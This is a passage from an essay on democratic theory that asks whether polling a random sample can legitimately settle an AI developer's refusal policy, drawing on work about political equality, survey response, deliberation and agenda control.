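Polling a random sample gives everyone an equal expected share of power, but a smaller one than a full vote would. Suppose that each person is equally likely to favor either side, independently of everyone else. One person's chance of tipping a majority vote among n people is then about √(2/(πn)), or about 1 in 20,000 when all 260 million vote. In a poll of 1,000 it is about 1 in 40, but a person must first be selected, so her chance beforehand is only about 1 in 10 million, roughly one five-hundredth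 of her chance in the full vote. Real votes do not fit this model, and in a lopsided contest both chances are practically zero. In a close contest, though, the poll's result would depend heavily on who happened to be in the sample.

### Whether an equal chance is an equal say

Some philosophers would accept an equal chance of selection as enough to treat people as equals. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defines political equality as either equal influence over a group's decisions or an equal chance of influencing them. He illustrates this with a procedure he calls lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one vote drawn at random decides the matter. Each voter has the same chance of casting the deciding vote, but supporters of a more popular option are more likely to get their way, because an option with 62% of the votes has a 62% chance of winning.

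Lottery voting is meant to help permanent minorities. If five people in a group of nine always vote together, majority rule gives the other four no influence. Saunders also imagines a society in which three-quarters of the people always want the cheaper policy and one-quarter always want the more beautiful one. Under majority rule, the minority would lose all of the first four decisions. Tossing a coin would give them two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population, and would ignore everyone's preferences. Under lottery voting, they would win once on average. Saunders defends lottery voting only for cases like this. He would still want courts to strike down unjust results, and perhaps a rule that an option needs a minimum level of support to win.

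Deciding by the majority in a poll of 1,000 has the drawback of lottery voting without this benefit. Almost everyone has no part in the result, yet the minority has no better prospects than in an ordinary majority vote. If 38% of the population want the model to answer the request, their chance of making up more than half of a random sample of 1,000 is practically zero. In lottery voting, everyone also expresses a wish before the draw, and anyone can improve her side's chances by persuading one more voter. Pollsters draw their sample first and ask only the people in it.

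Saunders allows that democracy might give some people more influence than others. If a decision affects women more than men, justice may require that women have a say in proportion to their greater stake. Random sampling alone does not weight people's answers by their stake. A pollster could give more weight to the answers of the people most affected, but someone would have to decide how large each group's stake was.

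Most political philosophers think that people are owed an equal *opportunity* for influence. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, calls this the orthodox view and counts Kolodny among its defenders. Wodak follows Arneson in defining an opportunity as a chance of getting something if one seeks it. A voter has an opportunity because she can cast a ballot if she tries, but trying doesn't affect a person's chance of being selected for a random poll. Someone who has studied the question for years and badly wants a say has the same 1 in 260,000 chance of being selected as someone who will hang up on the interviewer.

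Everyone equally lacks this opportunity before the draw, but a fair lottery can still leave people in very unequal positions. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, cites Elizabeth Anderson's example of a fair lottery to choose a plantation overseer, in which the losers have to work in gangs under the winner's arbitrary rule. A survey respondent has far less power than an overseer, because she is one of 1,000 and her power ends when she puts down the phone. If the poll were binding, however, respondents would still have a power that their neighbors lacked, and they could use it however they pleased.

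Ingham would count this against the poll. He argues that social equality requires an equal distribution of arbitrary power, the power to influence decisions according to one's own idiosyncratic preferences. An elected representative has far more power than an ordinary citizen, but a representative democracy need not give her more arbitrary power. A respondent to a binding poll would have less power than a representative, but all of it would be arbitrary. By this standard, a country would treat its people more equally by electing a parliament than by following a binding poll of a random sample.

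Jakobi argues in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* that an equal chance of selection by lot is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote, partly because it offers an equal chance of political influence, while a vote offers only equal impact. The argument has some force, since few people would notice losing a 1/260,000,000 share of the vote. But Jakobi is defending the selection of citizens for a real part in governing, whereas a randomly selected survey respondent only chooses among a few answers that somebody else has written.

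### Wodak's case for equal influence

Wodak rejects the orthodox view and holds that political equality is equality of influence itself. His main example comes from Australia, which in 1962 gave all its First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections. Other Australians had a legal duty to vote, backed by a $20 fine, and about 95% of the electorate turned out. First Nations citizens had no such duty until 1983, so officials expected many of them to stay home. Wodak cites historians who think the government wanted this.

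Wodak thinks First Nations citizens were plainly less than political equals because they had less actual influence. If equal opportunity were all that mattered, they would have had no complaint, since they could vote like everyone else and could also abstain without paying a fine, which if anything gave them more options. He doesn't think racial discrimination fully explains the wrong either. If the state chose at random which citizens had a duty to vote, it would discriminate against nobody, but the people it left out would still have a legitimate complaint. He says the same about taking the vote away by lottery.

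On Wodak's view, the state must treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. It must not try to make some of them less likely to take part, and it must sometimes make a special effort to involve those who don't. He compares the state to a research assistant who works for two coauthors. If one of them becomes discouraged and stops sending instructions, the assistant should ask that coauthor for them rather than simply follow the other.

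Survey interviewers do much the same, so Wodak's argument gives officials another reason to commission polls alongside elections. It also strengthens Verba's passing concession that people who lack the means to take part often lose the will to do so. Wodak cites research finding that whether people vote depends mainly on their motivation, more than on the burden of voting, and he argues that poverty produces apathy by alienating people from politics. An official who ignored the apathetic because they chose to be silent would make an earlier injustice worse.

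But if a state replaced a referendum with a poll, it would in effect take the vote away from 259,999,000 people by lottery. Wodak would presumably object even though the draw was fair, because the state could foresee that nearly all actual influence would go to 1,000 people.

Wodak's theory also raises a problem for elections, because representatives have far more influence than the citizens who elect them. He calls this the toughest question for his view and is unsure whether the available answers succeed. Someone who opposes binding polls but accepts parliaments would therefore do better to rely on opportunity, or on Ingham's point about arbitrary power. Wodak also holds that the state has a duty of political equality but private individuals don't. If companies don't have this duty either, the developer doesn't wrong its users by asking only 1,000 people, but it can't claim to have given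 everyone an equal say.

### Who actually answers

The argument so far applies to a perfect sample, but in practice most people whom pollsters try to reach never answer. Verba worried that refusal rates in the best academic surveys had risen from under 10% to between 25% and 30%. Pew Research Center's telephone response rate later fell from 25% to 9% in a decade, according to Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report*.

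Pew now surveys a standing panel of randomly recruited adults. In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members it sampled responded, a rate of 92%. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who never joined the panel or have left it, was 3% (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Pew's February survey on AI had the same cumulative rate, although 87% of the panel members sampled had responded (McClain, *Methodology*, 2026). AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) shows how this rate was calculated for a July survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Of the households selected, 24.9% joined the panel, and 29.7% of the panel members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying these gives a cumulative rate of 7.4%.

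A low response rate doesn't show that a poll is wrong. When Pew compared the survey that had a 9% response rate with one that reached 22%, and both with government data, it found few differences after weighting. But it is harder to maintain that everyone had an equal chance of a say. Some people refuse because they would rather do something else, and they are like citizens who choose not to vote. Others have no stable home or are working when interviewers call. AP-NORC interviews people only in English and Spanish, and its main sampling frame covers about 97% of the household population. Wodak notes that groups who seldom vote are also less responsive to polls, so polls may also miss the silent people whom Verba hoped to reach.

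Surveys do not always underrepresent the groups a critic would expect. Verba cites an analysis by John Brehm that found two major American surveys had too many women and older people, and seemed to overrepresent African Americans and underrepresent the rich.

Pollsters correct such imbalances by weighting. Suppose that people under 40 make up 40% of the adult population but only 200 of 1,000 respondents. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 40/20, or 2, and gives each of the 800 older respondents a weight of 60/80, or 0.75. The younger group then counts for 400 and the older group for 600, as they should. This makes the estimate less precise, because more now depends on fewer people. The usual approximation for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision, is

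(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each respondent's weight and Σ means the sum over all respondents. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.5625 + 200 × 4 = 1,250. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000/1,250 = 800, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

The loss in real polls can be larger. AP-NORC interviewed 1,165 people in July and reported a margin of error of 3.7 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 700 would have. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,682 people in February and reported a margin of 3.1 points, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 1,000.

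In the example, each younger respondent counts for 2.67 times as much as each older one. This restores the younger group's share, but it makes only groups equal, and only those the pollster chose to adjust for. AP-NORC adjusts for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and how people voted in 2024. A 30-year-old who never answers surveys still contributes nothing, and another 30-year-old counts twice in her place, which makes the error worse if the two disagree.

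Many polls do not begin with a random sample. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, recruited from people who sign up. Someone who has never joined cannot be selected, while a member may take part many times a year. Verba said that researchers reject polls on forms clipped from magazines because the respondents select themselves. The same objection applies to opt-in panels, although modern pollsters do much more to balance their samples. Unlike a random sample, an opt-in panel resembles an election in that a person who wants a say can do something to get one. But joining gives her only a chance of an invitation, and letting people volunteer brings back the bias toward the motivated that Verba wanted surveys to remove.

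### Which people count

Random sampling gives everyone in a population a chance of being selected, but the pollster chooses the population, and anyone outside it has no chance. In the United States, the Economist/YouGov poll covers adult citizens, while Pew and AP-NORC cover adults, including noncitizens. Either choice is fine for an estimate, as long as the pollster reports it. But if the result is supposed to be a decision, the choice determines who belongs to the demos, the group of people entitled to take part.

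The developer could poll its users, the citizens of its own country, or the whole world, and each choice might produce a different majority. Suppose 20% of American adults use the model, and 30% of these users want the refusal, compared with 70% of other adults. Among all adults, support is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%. The developer can truthfully report that 62% of the public wants the refusal and that 70% of its users do not. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but would not help anyone choose between them.

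One familiar answer in democratic theory is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Users have an obvious stake, since the model will refuse their requests. But answering a dangerous request may hurt other people, including some in other countries, and American adults make up less than one-twentieth of the world's adults. Another answer includes only those who are subject to a decision, as residents are subject to their country's laws. That would favor users, though most of them can stop using a product much more easily than they can leave a country. Saunders's suggestion that influence be proportional to stakes might allow a compromise among these groups, but people would also disagree about the proportions.

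The developer can't settle the matter with another poll, because it would first have to decide whom to ask. Elections have the same difficulty in principle, since earlier laws determine who can vote, and those laws have often excluded people unjustly. But officials settle who may vote before an election, and people can campaign to change the rule. A company that polls its users one month and the national public the next has no such rule, and may be tempted to prefer the population that agrees with it.

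### Unequal turnout

A defender of polls can fairly reply that elections do not treat people equally either. Wodak quotes Jason Brennan's list of the groups who vote more where voting is voluntary, including the rich, the old, the highly educated and the married. Pollsters correct for such gaps, so a well-weighted sample might match the whole population better than the people who vote do.

When the aim is to learn what the population wants, this is a good reason to consult polls as well as election results. Verba thought that surveys were like elections with better turnout and richer information. The turnout claim is much harder to defend now that a leading pollster has a cumulative response rate of 3%, although weighting may still give a poll a better cross-section of the population than an election. That weighting may itself rely on election results, as when AP-NORC adjusts its sample to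 match the official results of 2024.

The reply is weaker as an argument about equal standing. A poor citizen who did not vote in a referendum could have voted, though perhaps with more difficulty than a rich one. If the difficulty of getting to a polling place kept her away, the state failed to give her an equal opportunity, and it can open more polling places or move election day to a weekend. A citizen whom the pollsters did not select could have done nothing to be included, and this would be true even if the poll were better run.

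If Wodak is right that people are owed equal influence, then access to a polling place is not enough, and unequal turnout is a more serious defect. But his remedy is to get everyone to vote. Australia did that for most of its citizens with a $20 fine, and in 1983 it extended the duty to vote to the people it had left out.

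## Whether a decision needs reasons exchanged in public

Deliberative democrats, who put discussion at the center of democracy, think a decision made without an exchange of reasons lacks something important, even if everyone had an equal say. If every adult in a country voted on a rule and 62% favored it, the other 38% would know they were outnumbered. But they might never learn the majority's reasons or have their own objections heard.

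### Justifying rules to one another

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, describes the standard they apply. Citizens must justify to one another the coercive policies they all have to obey, using reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. If they do, each of them can regard the law as her own. If they don't, people who disagree with a law will see only others forcing them to comply. Applied to polls, the argument runs as follows:

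1. Citizens may impose a coercive rule on one another only if they justify it with reasons that everyone it binds can reasonably accept.
2. To justify a rule to people, one has to give them reasons and answer their objections.
3. Someone who reports a count of opinions, however accurately, has not yet done either.
4. So a count of opinions is not enough to make it legitimate to impose the rule.

One might deny the third premise, because the fact that most people want something can itself be a reason to do it. For example, it is a good reason to paint the town hall green. But if a woman objects that a rule wrongs her, telling her how many people disagree does not answer her objection.

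The second premise is more open to dispute. A wise official could work out which rule everyone has good reason to accept without discussing it with anybody. Lafont replies that the people bound by a decision must endorse it themselves, and that discussion is how they come to be convinced. Lafont also thinks discussion gives hope to a minority that always loses, because a better argument could change the majority's mind. Saunders would instead give such a minority a lottery.

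Much of this tradition goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion* lists the features he thought a setting for such discussion should have: universal access, rational debate and disregard for speakers' rank. Western democracies have generally lacked these features, so the standard counts against them as well as against polls.

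The standard concerns coercion, and a chatbot's refusal is not a law, but the developer's users might reasonably want something similar. If the company tells a user that answering her request could help someone poison a neighbor, she can reply that the same information is in any pharmacology textbook. Telling her that 62% of respondents wanted the refusal gives her no argument to answer.

### What an interview leaves out

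Suppose one of the developer's respondents says the model should refuse. She may have a reason, but the interviewer doesn't ask for it and wouldn't pass it on to anyone. One of the 38% is a pharmacist who needs such answers at work, but they never speak, so she doesn't learn how a refusal would affect him. Nobody mentions the textbook to her. If she later thinks it over and changes her mind, the polling firm won't find out.

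Pollsters have good reason to leave argument out of their interviews, since an interviewer who argued with respondents would change the opinions she was supposed to record. Some researchers accept such changes and let a sample discuss an issue before polling it again, but the second poll no longer estimates what the public currently thinks.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) treats surveys as very unequal conversations rather than passive measurement. Researchers write the questions, set the options and decide what the answers mean, while respondents choose only what to do with the options. Some respondents use them to cheer for their party or to mock researchers they think are biased. Others say they voted when they didn't, because they want to seem to do their civic duty. A man may believe politicians should accept election results but tell an interviewer the opposite out of solidarity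 with his party.

Answers like these are political acts, as the paper argues, but they are not reasons others can examine. If some of the 62% chose "refuse" in order to show what kind of people they are, the pharmacist can't tell which ones did or answer them.

### Blumer's objection

The sociologist Herbert Blumer, in a 1948 paper reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), argued that pollsters were not measuring public opinion. In his view, society is organized into groups, such as unions, corporations and farmers' associations, which differ greatly in power. Opinion forms largely as the leaders of these groups take positions and clash. It takes effect when groups and individuals press their views on decision-makers through letters, petitions, lobbying and meetings. A legislator has to judge who is behind each view and how much they count.

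A pollster selects separate individuals and gives them all the same weight. Blumer complained that nobody reading the result can tell whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant laborer, whether she belongs to a group working on the issue, or whether she will act on her opinion or soon forget it.

Blumer thought polls predicted elections successfully because people cast ballots as separate individuals with equal weight, much as they buy toothpaste. In his view, this success did not show that sampling also suits a process in which people act through groups and have unequal influence. A defender of polls might say that public opinion *ought* to be an equal count of everybody, as in an election. Blumer answered that this was a proposal for reform, not a defense of polling as a way to study public opinion as it is.

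Blumer shows that polls give a poor picture of organized pressure, but this is no evidence that organized pressure has more authority than a poll. He was describing how opinion takes effect, and said he was not concerned with whether it should happen that way. Verba would say that surveys ought to correct an archbishop's extra influence. Habermas's ideal of disregarding rank also counts against that influence, since an argument is no better for coming from an archbishop.

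Deliberative democrats can still use part of Blumer's account. People often work out their opinions by responding to one another, and organized groups do much of the responding. If a pharmacists' association published an objection to the refusal, the company or a patients' group might publish a reply, and people who had never considered the question could read both. Blumer wanted to improve public opinion in roughly this way, by rousing and organizing people with an interest in an issue. He thought a poll-style referendum could at best be a "corrective supplement", which is close to what Verba recommended half a century later.

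### Answers that change between interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents did not bring settled opinions to the interview, which gives less ground for supposing that they had reasons for their answers. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. From congressional voting records, he estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

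The first interview predicted people's answers in the third as accurately as the second did. If people had been changing their minds, the second should have been the better predictor, since there had been less time for change. Converse found only one plausible explanation, that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. He called this the "black and white" model.

If s is the share of people with a fixed opinion, they all repeat their answers, and half of the others do so by luck. The share on the same side twice is therefore

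s + (1 − s)/2

which equals 13/20 when s is 0.3. On this model, about 30% of people have an opinion on a typical question and 70% are in effect tossing coins. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, which was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse put the share of the electorate with real opinions on it at less than 20%. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

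Badly written questions could also have produced unstable answers. Converse checked this by looking at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in their interviews. These people answered the same questions much more consistently, so the wording worked well enough for those who cared about the issue.

Suppose the developer's poll fits this model. The 70% without an opinion split evenly and contribute 35 of the 62 points for the refusal. The other 27 points come from the 30% with an opinion, who favor the refusal by nine to one, so the coin tossers make the majority look smaller than it is among people with an opinion. But more than half of the people in the majority have no reason for their answer, so they could not justify the refusal to the pharmacist even if he met them.

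In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) offer a kinder explanation. They report a study that interviewed the same people in January and June 1980. On questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Some scholars had argued against Converse that people have stable attitudes but that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman think both sides wrongly expect a person to have a single attitude on each issue. They argue that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side or the other, and base their answers on whichever come to mind at the time.

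The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed Vincent Sartori at length about guaranteed incomes. He thought that most of the rich did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work, and he couldn't decide how to weigh the two. A pollster would have recorded him as for or against, depending on which thought came to mind first. He had plenty of reasons but needed time to weigh them against each other.

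In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller stands by the core of the model from his 1992 book but says the book overstated the importance of survey answers that political elites induce. He thinks it also understated the force of opinions that elites can't easily shape, including some that people may be unable to express to an interviewer. His revision makes the public look less pliable, but it also suggests that an interview can miss what matters most to people.

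### The stable public

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1988) drew a much more favorable conclusion from the public as a whole in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*. They collected American policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of the 1,128 questions, collective opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points, the smallest change they counted as significant. The rest showed 556 significant changes, 44% of them smaller than 10 points. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal rapid reversals, only 18% showed any.

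When opinion did change, it was usually for an understandable reason. In recessions, for example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space program. The totals also did not split evenly on every question, as they would have if people had answered by tossing a coin. Page and Shapiro conclude that collective opinion is real and generally sensible, and that governments should pay more attention to it.

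A poll's total can stay the same while many individuals change their answers. If everyone were as torn as Sartori, and each person had a 62% chance of thinking first of a reason for the refusal, the chance that someone would give the same answer in two interviews would be 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%. Almost half the population would switch sides between polls, yet both polls would show about 62% support for the refusal. The developer could not identify a minority to whom it owed a justification, because everyone would be in the minority 38% of the time.

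A poll total can also be stable and still depend on the wording of the question. In the mid-1980s, according to Brookings, interviewers for the General Social Survey asked some Americans whether the country was spending too little on "welfare", and 20% to 25% said yes. When they asked others about "assistance to the poor", 63% to 65% said yes. Each figure barely changed over three years, though the two were about 40 points apart. A supporter of cutting these programs could therefore cite one stable figure as public opinion, and an opponent could cite the other.

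Page and Shapiro have a better reply to the deliberative democrats. They argue that the exchange of reasons has already taken place by the time a pollster calls. Experts, commentators and politicians argue about policy in the media, people talk it over with family, friends and coworkers, and this debate refines the opinions that respondents report. Page and Shapiro found that media reports of what experts and commentators said were among the best predictors of how opinion would change.

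This reply works best for questions the public has argued about for years. Pollsters presumably repeat a question mostly when the issue stays in the news, so the evidence may come from just those cases. The developer's question is more like the one about electric power, which Converse thought many people had never considered before the interview and would not consider again until the next. Page and Shapiro also worry about the debate itself, because they report that officials often mislead the public, especially about foreign affairs. They would not welcome a government's responsiveness to preferences it had manipulated.

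### Reasons and the secret ballot

Nearly everything in this case against polls seems to apply to elections too. A voter marks her ballot alone and leaves without telling anyone why. She may never have spoken to a person her vote will hurt, and she may know no more about the issues than a survey respondent. Lafont herself points out that in elections the people make crucial decisions by secret ballot, without any deliberative filter. It is hard to see why this should disqualify polls if it doesn't disqualify votes.

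Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), accept the criticism of elections and propose ending the secret ballot. They imagine a middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis in 1988 who would be $12,000 better off under Bush. On favorable assumptions, his chance of deciding the election is 1 in 12,000, so voting for Bush is worth one dollar to him. If he has friends who admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them honestly that he voted for Dukakis may be worth more. Votes in a large electorate are therefore not a reliable guide to which result people would prefer. The secret ballot also protects people who vote out of whim, prejudice or malice, because nobody can ask them to explain themselves.

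Under open voting, a person would expect friends and colleagues to ask about her vote. She could hardly answer only that her candidate suited her own interests. She would need reasons that mattered to them as well, and the easiest way to have such reasons is to vote for what she thinks best for everyone. Brennan and Pettit would let several people into the polling station at once and have each candidate's supporters use a separate booth. Officials would keep no record of how individuals voted. John Stuart Mill had favored open voting on similar grounds, having come to think that by about 1860 selfish voters were a greater danger than bullying landlords.

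One worry about public voting is that people would bribe or threaten voters. Brennan and Pettit answer that a large electorate would cost too much to buy, and that the law and rival organizations such as unions and employers would restrain blackmail. They concede that secrecy protects people from intimidation, and would keep it where violence is a real threat, citing Northern Ireland. They also expect people with varied acquaintances to find it hard to vote in a way that pleases everyone. That seems optimistic in a small town where nearly everybody supports the same party, and they acknowledge in a footnote that social pressure may be harmful in closed, homogeneous communities.

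If they are right, a secret vote and a confidential survey answer have the same defect. Some evidence suggests that voters are less careless than this implies. Brennan and Pettit cite Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet's finding that Americans judge the party in power much more by the state of the national economy than by their own finances. Voters seem to judge this way in secret, but survey respondents might too.

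### What surrounds a vote

Elections have a clearer advantage in what happens before and after people vote. An election has a date, so everyone who hopes to win knows months ahead what voters will be deciding. Candidates and campaigners have a motive to give reasons and to attack their opponents' reasons, and even voters who would never look for objections will probably hear a few. The developer's respondents get no notice of the question. The pharmacist learns of the poll only when the company publishes the result, too late to persuade any of the respondents.

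In 1997, Houston held a referendum on the city's affirmative action programs. According to Brookings, the city council dropped a proposed wording about banning "preferential treatment", which polls suggested voters would approve, and instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracts and hiring. Voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%, although its legal effect would have been the same under either wording. The council changed the question only after a tumultuous public debate, and opponents of affirmative action challenged the new wording in court. Pollsters also choose between wordings, such as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", but most of the people whose opinions they report never know about the choice.

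A party that wants a majority has to defend one program to people with different interests, and it lasts long enough for opponents to hold its earlier statements against it. Parties also help voters who know little because, as Page and Shapiro point out, people can reach opinions that fit their own values by taking cues from leaders and groups they trust. Survey respondents can use these cues too when the parties have taken sides, but probably no party has a position on the developer's refusal.

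After an election, legislators have to turn promises into laws. Ministers give their reasons on the record, opponents answer them, and members can amend a bill if someone shows that it would hurt people they had overlooked. A disciplined majority may ignore the objections, but the losers will have heard an official reason that they can attack at the next election. If a government or company simply carried out the result of a poll, nobody would have to give a reason. Officials could point to the result, and the respondents would have no duty to explain their answers.

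Real campaigns often fall well short of a public exchange of reasons. Converse found that hardly any political information had ever spread through the American public as fast as the news in 1960 that the Democratic candidate was Catholic, which was no argument for or against his policies. Page and Shapiro observe that candidates gain by being vague and that journalists' coverage is often superficial. A local referendum that few people notice may involve less exchange of reasons than a national poll on abortion, which Americans have argued about for decades. People polled in the last week of a referendum campaign have also heard the same arguments as the voters.

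Voting and polling therefore differ in degree, depending on how much debate surrounds each. The difference is large when a company polls people on a new and technical question, and small when pollsters ask about an old controversy. Even then, a democratic government has to defend its decision to an organized opposition, while someone who merely follows a poll does not.

People who reject the first premise of the deliberative argument will not find this defect decisive. Peter Singer thinks the outvoted should comply because majority rule is a fair compromise, whether or not anyone has convinced them. Arneson would ask only whether the decision protects people's interests and rights, and would value debate as far as it helped protect them. Both could add that people may argue about abortion in good faith all their lives without finding reasons that everyone accepts. Brennan and Pettit think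 highly of public argument, but they also expect disagreement to remain afterward and a procedure such as a plurality vote to settle the matter.

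## Who controls a poll and who answers for its use

A vote can settle an argument only after somebody has decided what people will vote on and how officials will count the ballots. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether to poll the public at all, what to ask, which answers to offer, how to count them, what to publish and what to do about the result. The developer makes all six choices in its own poll, alone or with the firm it pays, while its 1,000 respondents only choose among the answers offered.

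In an election, these choices belong to different people. Legislators set the counting rule in advance, and anyone who meets the legal conditions can run. Officials have to announce the result even if the government dislikes it, and the winner takes office. Referendums are more like polls, since governments often decide whether to hold one and how to word it. But in some countries citizens can call one themselves. In Switzerland, they can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures.

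### Choosing the question

Dahl, in *On Political Equality*, includes "final control of the agenda" among the features of an ideal democracy. Only the demos must have the opportunity to decide how, and whether, its members choose what goes on the agenda, and they can always reopen a policy. A ruler who let people vote freely on street names but kept decisions about taxes and war for himself would fail this test, however fairly he counted the votes. The demos can leave the drafting of proposals to a parliament, as long as it can take the job back.

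Dahl also sets out which institutions a large country needs to meet each part of the ideal. For control of the agenda, he lists elected representatives, free expression, independent sources of information, freedom to form associations, and the inclusion of every member of the demos. He lists free and frequent elections under voting equality and participation. On this account, people control the agenda largely through what they do between votes, such as organizing, publishing and petitioning.

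Carpenter (2022) notes in *Agenda Democracy* that James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both designed ideal republics in which the people voted on proposals that others put to them. In ancient Greece, by contrast, both elite theorists and ordinary citizens thought that democracy required the power to set the agenda, as well as the power to decide, to be widely shared, according to Landauer (2023) in *Demos (a)kurios?*.

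Real democracies often fall short of Dahl's standard. Carpenter expects their agendas to be under tight and rather undemocratic control, and cites the segregated American South, where governments kept race relations out of politics. But outsiders have sometimes forced a subject onto the agenda. In much of the early debate about slavery in Britain and the United States, people assumed that legislatures could not or should not regulate it, until antislavery campaigners petitioned legislatures to take it up. A survey respondent who thinks the developer has asked the wrong question can answer it anyway or decline, but she can't make the developer ask a different one.

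The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made this a central part of his criticism of polls. Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, a lecture he had given the year before, argued that every poll rests on three assumptions, which he called postulates:

1. Everyone is able to have an opinion.
2. All opinions have the same value.
3. People agree about which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu considered most complaints about samples unfounded, but he thought these assumptions would distort even a technically perfect poll. Converse had already given reasons to doubt that everyone has an opinion. When Bourdieu denied that opinions have equal value, he was describing, as Blumer did, how much influence they have rather than how much they deserve. He said that an education minister acts on telephone calls and a visit from a dean, and would act quite differently if he followed a poll.

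Bourdieu's objection to the assumption that people agree on which questions to ask does more to weaken a poll's authority. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963 and more than 200 from after May 1968, when student protests and a general strike shook the government. Most of the questions reflected the concerns of people in power. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether schools should change the curriculum or teaching methods.

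The count alone doesn't show that the government was steering the pollsters. Pollsters tend to ask about whatever is in the news, and many French people probably cared more about education after May 1968. But students had put education on the agenda by protesting, not by answering surveys. When pollsters took up the subject, people who cared more about the curriculum than about politics in schools had no way to change the questions.

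The choice of questions can even affect what kind of people respondents appear to be. Bourdieu reports that support for less repressive schooling and for the sexual independence of married couples rose with social class, while support for strikes by professors fell. Sociologists such as Seymour Lipset had concluded from questions about authority and personal liberty that the working class was authoritarian. If they had asked about strikes, they would have found workers more open to change than the higher classes.

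### Choosing the options and the count

Suppose the developer asks 100 people to rank three policies: refusing the request (A), answering with a warning (B) and answering in full (C). Of these people, 35 rank them A, B, C and 33 rank them B, C, A. The other 32 dislike half measures and rank them C, A, B. If the pollster had offered only two of the policies, the result would have depended on which two:

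| Options offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse, or answer with a warning | Refuse, 67 to 33 |
| Answer with a warning, or answer in full | Warning, 68 to 32 |
| Answer in full, or refuse | Answer in full, 65 to 35 |

This is a majority cycle, like the one among Ingham's three groups who disagreed about a war. Every policy loses to another by about two to one, so the developer can truthfully report a large majority for whichever policy it prefers.

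If the pollster offers all three policies, she can still affect the result by choosing how to count the answers. If she counts first choices, refusal wins with 35. If she counts how many people put each policy in their top two, the warning wins with 68, against 67 for refusal and 65 for a full answer. She could also hold a knockout, in which people choose between two policies and then between the winner and the third. The policy left out of the first round then always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

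Votes have the same problem, and politicians have exploited it. Carpenter recalls how Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed an early attempt to let voters elect US senators directly by attaching a provision on enforcing federal voting rights, which Southern senators could not accept. If Depew's motive was purely strategic, as the political scientist William Riker believed, he removed an option that much of the public would have wanted put to a simple vote.

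The difference is again who fixes the rule and when. Depew's colleagues could see what he was doing and oppose it. A pollster who has collected rankings can try every rule in private and publish the result her client likes best. Readers would discover this only if she also published the rankings.

A sponsor can also ask about reasons instead of conclusions. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, shows that consistent individuals can produce inconsistent majorities when the issues are logically connected. Suppose a third of the public thinks a particular request is dangerous and that models should refuse dangerous requests. Another third agrees that it is dangerous but would leave the decision to users. The remaining third thinks models should refuse dangerous requests but that this one is harmless. Two-thirds then call the request dangerous, and two-thirds say models should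 refuse dangerous requests. Yet if nobody has another reason for refusing it, two-thirds also think the model should answer.

The pollster must also decide how to treat people who give no answer. Bourdieu gives an example in which 20% of a sample favor the government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not reply. If the pollster drops the 30%, support becomes 20/70, or 29%, and opposition becomes 50/70, or 71%, although no one has changed an answer. If 30% of the developer's respondents had not replied and the firm had dropped them, its 62% would represent only 43% of the people interviewed.

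Bourdieu points out that election officials leave out blank ballots in the same way. But voters can find out beforehand that officials will do this. He also found that French women gave more non-replies than men, and that the gap widened as the questions became more political. Less educated people gave more non-replies to questions that required knowledge. Communist voters would tend not to answer a question about Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1968. So a pollster who drops the non-replies removes many people who think politics is not for them, and others who find a question too awkward to answer.

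### From the result to the headline

A sponsor who dislikes a poll's result can keep it private. In 1971, H.R. Haldeman, President Richard Nixon's chief of staff, refused to show another aide an April poll about veterans and told him the president had ordered that nobody see it. An official who withheld a referendum count would be breaking the law.

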